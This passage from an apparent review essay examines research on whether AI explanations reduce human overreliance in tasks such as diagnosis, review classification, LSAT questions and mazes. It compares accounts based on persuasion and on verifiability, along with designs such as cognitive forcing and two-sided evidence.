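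Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists, by contrast, were more accurate with step-by-step reasons than with a diagnosis alone. The two results may not conflict, since a benefit of one to four points would fit both confidence intervals. If the difference is real, it could come from the users, because the radiologists were working in their own specialty and many of the primary care doctors didn't know rare skin diseases well enough to judge an argument about them. The radiologists also had a short case description, so the reasons could connect symptoms to the scan. Asking GPT-4 for steps also slightly improved its diagnoses in the radiology trial. In the skin experiments, a separate classifier had already chosen the answer before GPT-4V explained it, so asking for reasons couldn't improve the advice.

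### Do explanations simply persuade people?

One account of overreliance is that an explanation works as an argument for the AI's answer, making people more willing to accept that answer whether or not it is right. The best-known evidence comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), in which Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT.

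In many earlier experiments, the AI was far more accurate than the people, so an explanation could raise their scores just by leading them to follow the AI. Bansal and colleagues removed this accuracy gap by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Everyone with AI support saw the AI's confidence score, and some groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that favoured the AI's answer. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by an expert.

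On all three tasks, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant improvement. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and score, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

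The book reviews were an exception. Highlights improved people's performance by about 5% on reviews the AI had misjudged. Bansal and colleagues point out that people found most of these reviews easy. An argument for a wrong answer is less persuasive to someone who can already see that it is wrong. Participants also learned the right answer after each review, so they may have become more careful after watching the AI fail on obvious cases.

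### Or do they help when they make checking cheaper?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a second account of overreliance in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people decide whether to check an answer by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain by getting it right. Many people will accept the answer unchecked if checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, but more will check if it takes much less time.

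In one study, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four exits, only one of which was reachable, and the AI named the right one 80% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's choice, and others also saw its proposed path drawn through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

Some invented timings show why maze size should matter. Suppose a large maze takes five minutes to solve and 30 seconds to check by tracing the AI's path, and the AI gets one maze in five wrong. Solving all five mazes takes 25 minutes. Tracing all five paths and then solving the maze the AI got wrong takes seven and a half minutes. If the mazes are so small that each takes 20 seconds to solve and ten to trace, the same approach saves only half a minute over all five.

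The first experiment, with 340 people, partly confirmed this. On the largest mazes (50 × 50 squares), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice. On the small and medium mazes, the path made no difference, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. In later experiments, paths reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check, such as when they were drawn as a line instead of written as directions like "left, up, right, up". People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a right answer earned them more money.

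The X-ray has "pneumonia, 0.82" beside it and a red patch over the lower left lung. The doctor can see at a glance that the lung is cloudy there, so she knows the highlighted area looks abnormal. But fluid from heart failure can make a lung cloudy too. To check the diagnosis, she still has to examine the heart and the other lung and think about the patient's history, just as she would have done without the heatmap.

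*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses this distinction as the basis for a general theory that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. A heatmap can reveal a serious fault, for example by highlighting something outside the lungs on a scan for lung cancer. But such obvious faults are rare, and the diagnosis may be right even if the classifier reached it for a bad reason. The doctor then has to start again from the image, so the explanation hasn't saved her any time.

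Fok and Weld's variation on the maze explains the difficulty better. Suppose all three exits are reachable and the question is which is closest. The AI draws a path to the exit it has chosen. The user can confirm that the path is valid, but not that it is shorter than the paths to the other two exits. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation won't help much, but that drawing the shortest path to every exit would. Diagnosis usually requires the same kind of comparison, because a doctor who sees evidence for pneumonia still has to weigh it against the evidence for heart failure.

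To support the theory, Fok and Weld classified 29 published tests of explanations. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people and the AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score seemed to be enough to produce the improvement without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already public. It would be more convincing if people who hadn't seen the results had done the classification.

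A newer experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows that the type of explanation doesn't determine whether people can check it. On ten LSAT questions, people who saw reasons written by ChatGPT-5 scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. They accepted more of its right answers (89.2% vs. 62.5%) and corrected more of its mistakes (47.5% vs. 27.5%). Explanations that experts had written for Bansal and colleagues' study raised accuracy only to 55.5%. On the visual puzzles, written reasons gave no significant benefit, and people who saw them corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes.

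This fits fairly well with the idea that explanations help when people can check them. An LSAT question contains everything needed to judge an argument about it, so a careful reader can follow each step. Reasons for a visual puzzle describe shapes in words, and the reader has to match every phrase to the picture. But each group had only 20 people. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected mistakes, which looks like a copying error, so it's unclear how strong the evidence is that people corrected more mistakes.

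The effort needed to check an explanation also depends on the user. A dermatologist can assess "irregular border" in a moment, and she knows how often harmless moles have one. A lay person would have to study dermatology first, so he can't check the explanation with any reasonable effort. This is probably much of the reason the same explanation can help one user and mislead another.

The effort of checking can't be the whole reason, though. If people merely ignored explanations that took too much effort to check, they would follow wrong advice as often as people who saw only the answer. But the lay people in the skin experiment followed wrong advice more often when they saw written reasons. The effort of checking can explain why an explanation fails to protect people, but we also need persuasion to explain why it does additional harm.

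### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people don't check the AI because checking takes effort, a system could require some of that effort. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. In 2021, Buçinca and two colleagues tested several forms of it, including making people decide before they saw the advice and making them wait for it. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these measures reduced overreliance, but people also accepted fewer of the AI's right answers. When the AI is usually right, that loss can cancel the benefit. People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which makes it hard to persuade people to use them.

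The skin experiments also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Half of each group diagnosed first and then saw the advice, while the other half saw the advice first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same either way, for both doctors and lay people. But seeing the advice first seemed to make people more deferential. The share that Xu and colleagues classed as deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher among lay people, which wasn't statistically significant, and 19 points higher among doctors given written reasons. The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, but only the deference results support this, since diagnosing first didn't improve overall accuracy.

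Cohen and colleagues used the same order to separate the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles and told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Each person first chose an answer alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They then saw either a heatmap or written reasons and could change their answer again. At every stage, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

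| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but they became more confident only when they then saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy further. The explanation's effect didn't vary significantly with whether the AI was right. Such extra confidence could lead a doctor to skip a test that would have revealed her mistake.

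The design makes it a little too easy for the explanation to fail. The explanation appeared only after people had considered the puzzle twice and decided what to do about the AI's answer, so few may have been willing to change their minds again. The study also had no group that looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation, so the extra look could have raised confidence by itself, although the second look didn't.

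The experiment also shows a drawback of deciding first. Even after seeing answers from an AI that was supposedly right three quarters of the time, people solved only half of the puzzles. Each extra point of confidence in their own answer cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This protects people whose confidence is justified, but it makes others reject good advice.

Deciding first takes time as well. Suppose it adds a minute to each of the 60 X-rays that a radiologist reads in a day, and the classifier is wrong on three of them. If the extra step stops her from following one of those three wrong answers, she has spent an hour preventing one error. That hour may be well worth spending for cancers but much less so for minor fractures, particularly if she also rejects a right answer that she would otherwise have accepted.

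### Evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller proposed a more radical change in 2023, which he called "evaluative AI". The system gives the evidence for and against each of several options without recommending one, and the user decides among them. For the X-ray, it might list the cloudy lower lung and the fever as evidence for pneumonia, and an enlarged heart as evidence against it. Under heart failure, the enlarged heart would count in favour and the fever against. The doctor can then compare the options instead of checking one argument. Fok and Weld note that this may also stop people from fixing on the first answer they see. They class it as a form of cognitive forcing, which usually slows people down, takes more effort and leaves them less satisfied.

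The "judicial" protocol from Cabitza's team applies a similar idea to diagnosis, but its good results came from only ten clinicians. Larger experiments with lay people are therefore also relevant, although most of those experiments still included some kind of recommendation.

Bansal and colleagues showed some participants the AI's recommendation on a review, along with highlights for both possible verdicts. In a pilot study with 50 people per group, these two-sided highlights misled people less than one-sided highlights when the AI was wrong, but helped them less when it was right. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly in the main experiment. Fewer people rated the two-sided explanations as useful.

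Bansal and colleagues then tried to combine the benefits of both by showing the opposing evidence only when the AI's confidence was low. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy still didn't improve significantly. This may be because, as in Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's income experiment, people who doubted the AI usually had no better answer of their own. Users also got no warning from the display when the AI was confident and wrong.

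Two-sided evidence has another drawback when a language model writes it, because a capable model can make a plausible case for almost any diagnosis. If the arguments for pneumonia and heart failure sound equally good, the doctor can't tell from them that the classifier rated pneumonia far more likely, which is the most useful information in its output. This may be why, in Si and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim helped fact-checkers avoid its mistakes but made them less accurate when it was right.

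### Explanations on request

A system could also hide the explanation until someone asks for it. A doctor who is satisfied with the answer would then spend no time on the explanation, and one who is worried about a particular feature could ask about it. Fok and Weld see promise in such interactive explanations, but warn that they often take more time and effort to use well and can reinforce people's existing biases. For example, a doctor who suspects pneumonia may ask only for the evidence that supports it.

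People also have to recognise when they need an explanation. In Nagendran and colleagues' eye-tracking study, explanations were already on the screen, but intensive-care doctors paid no more attention to them when the advice was unsafe. It seems unlikely that the doctors would have asked for explanations if none had been displayed.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the system could choose the explanation instead, giving a short reason in routine cases and showing similar cases or conflicting features when the doctor's first diagnosis differs from the classifier's. This requires her to record a diagnosis every time, so it brings back the drawback of deciding first. She would also get the extra evidence when she and the classifier disagree, which already gives her a reason to look again. If both mistake heart failure for pneumonia, she would see only the short reason for the wrong answer.
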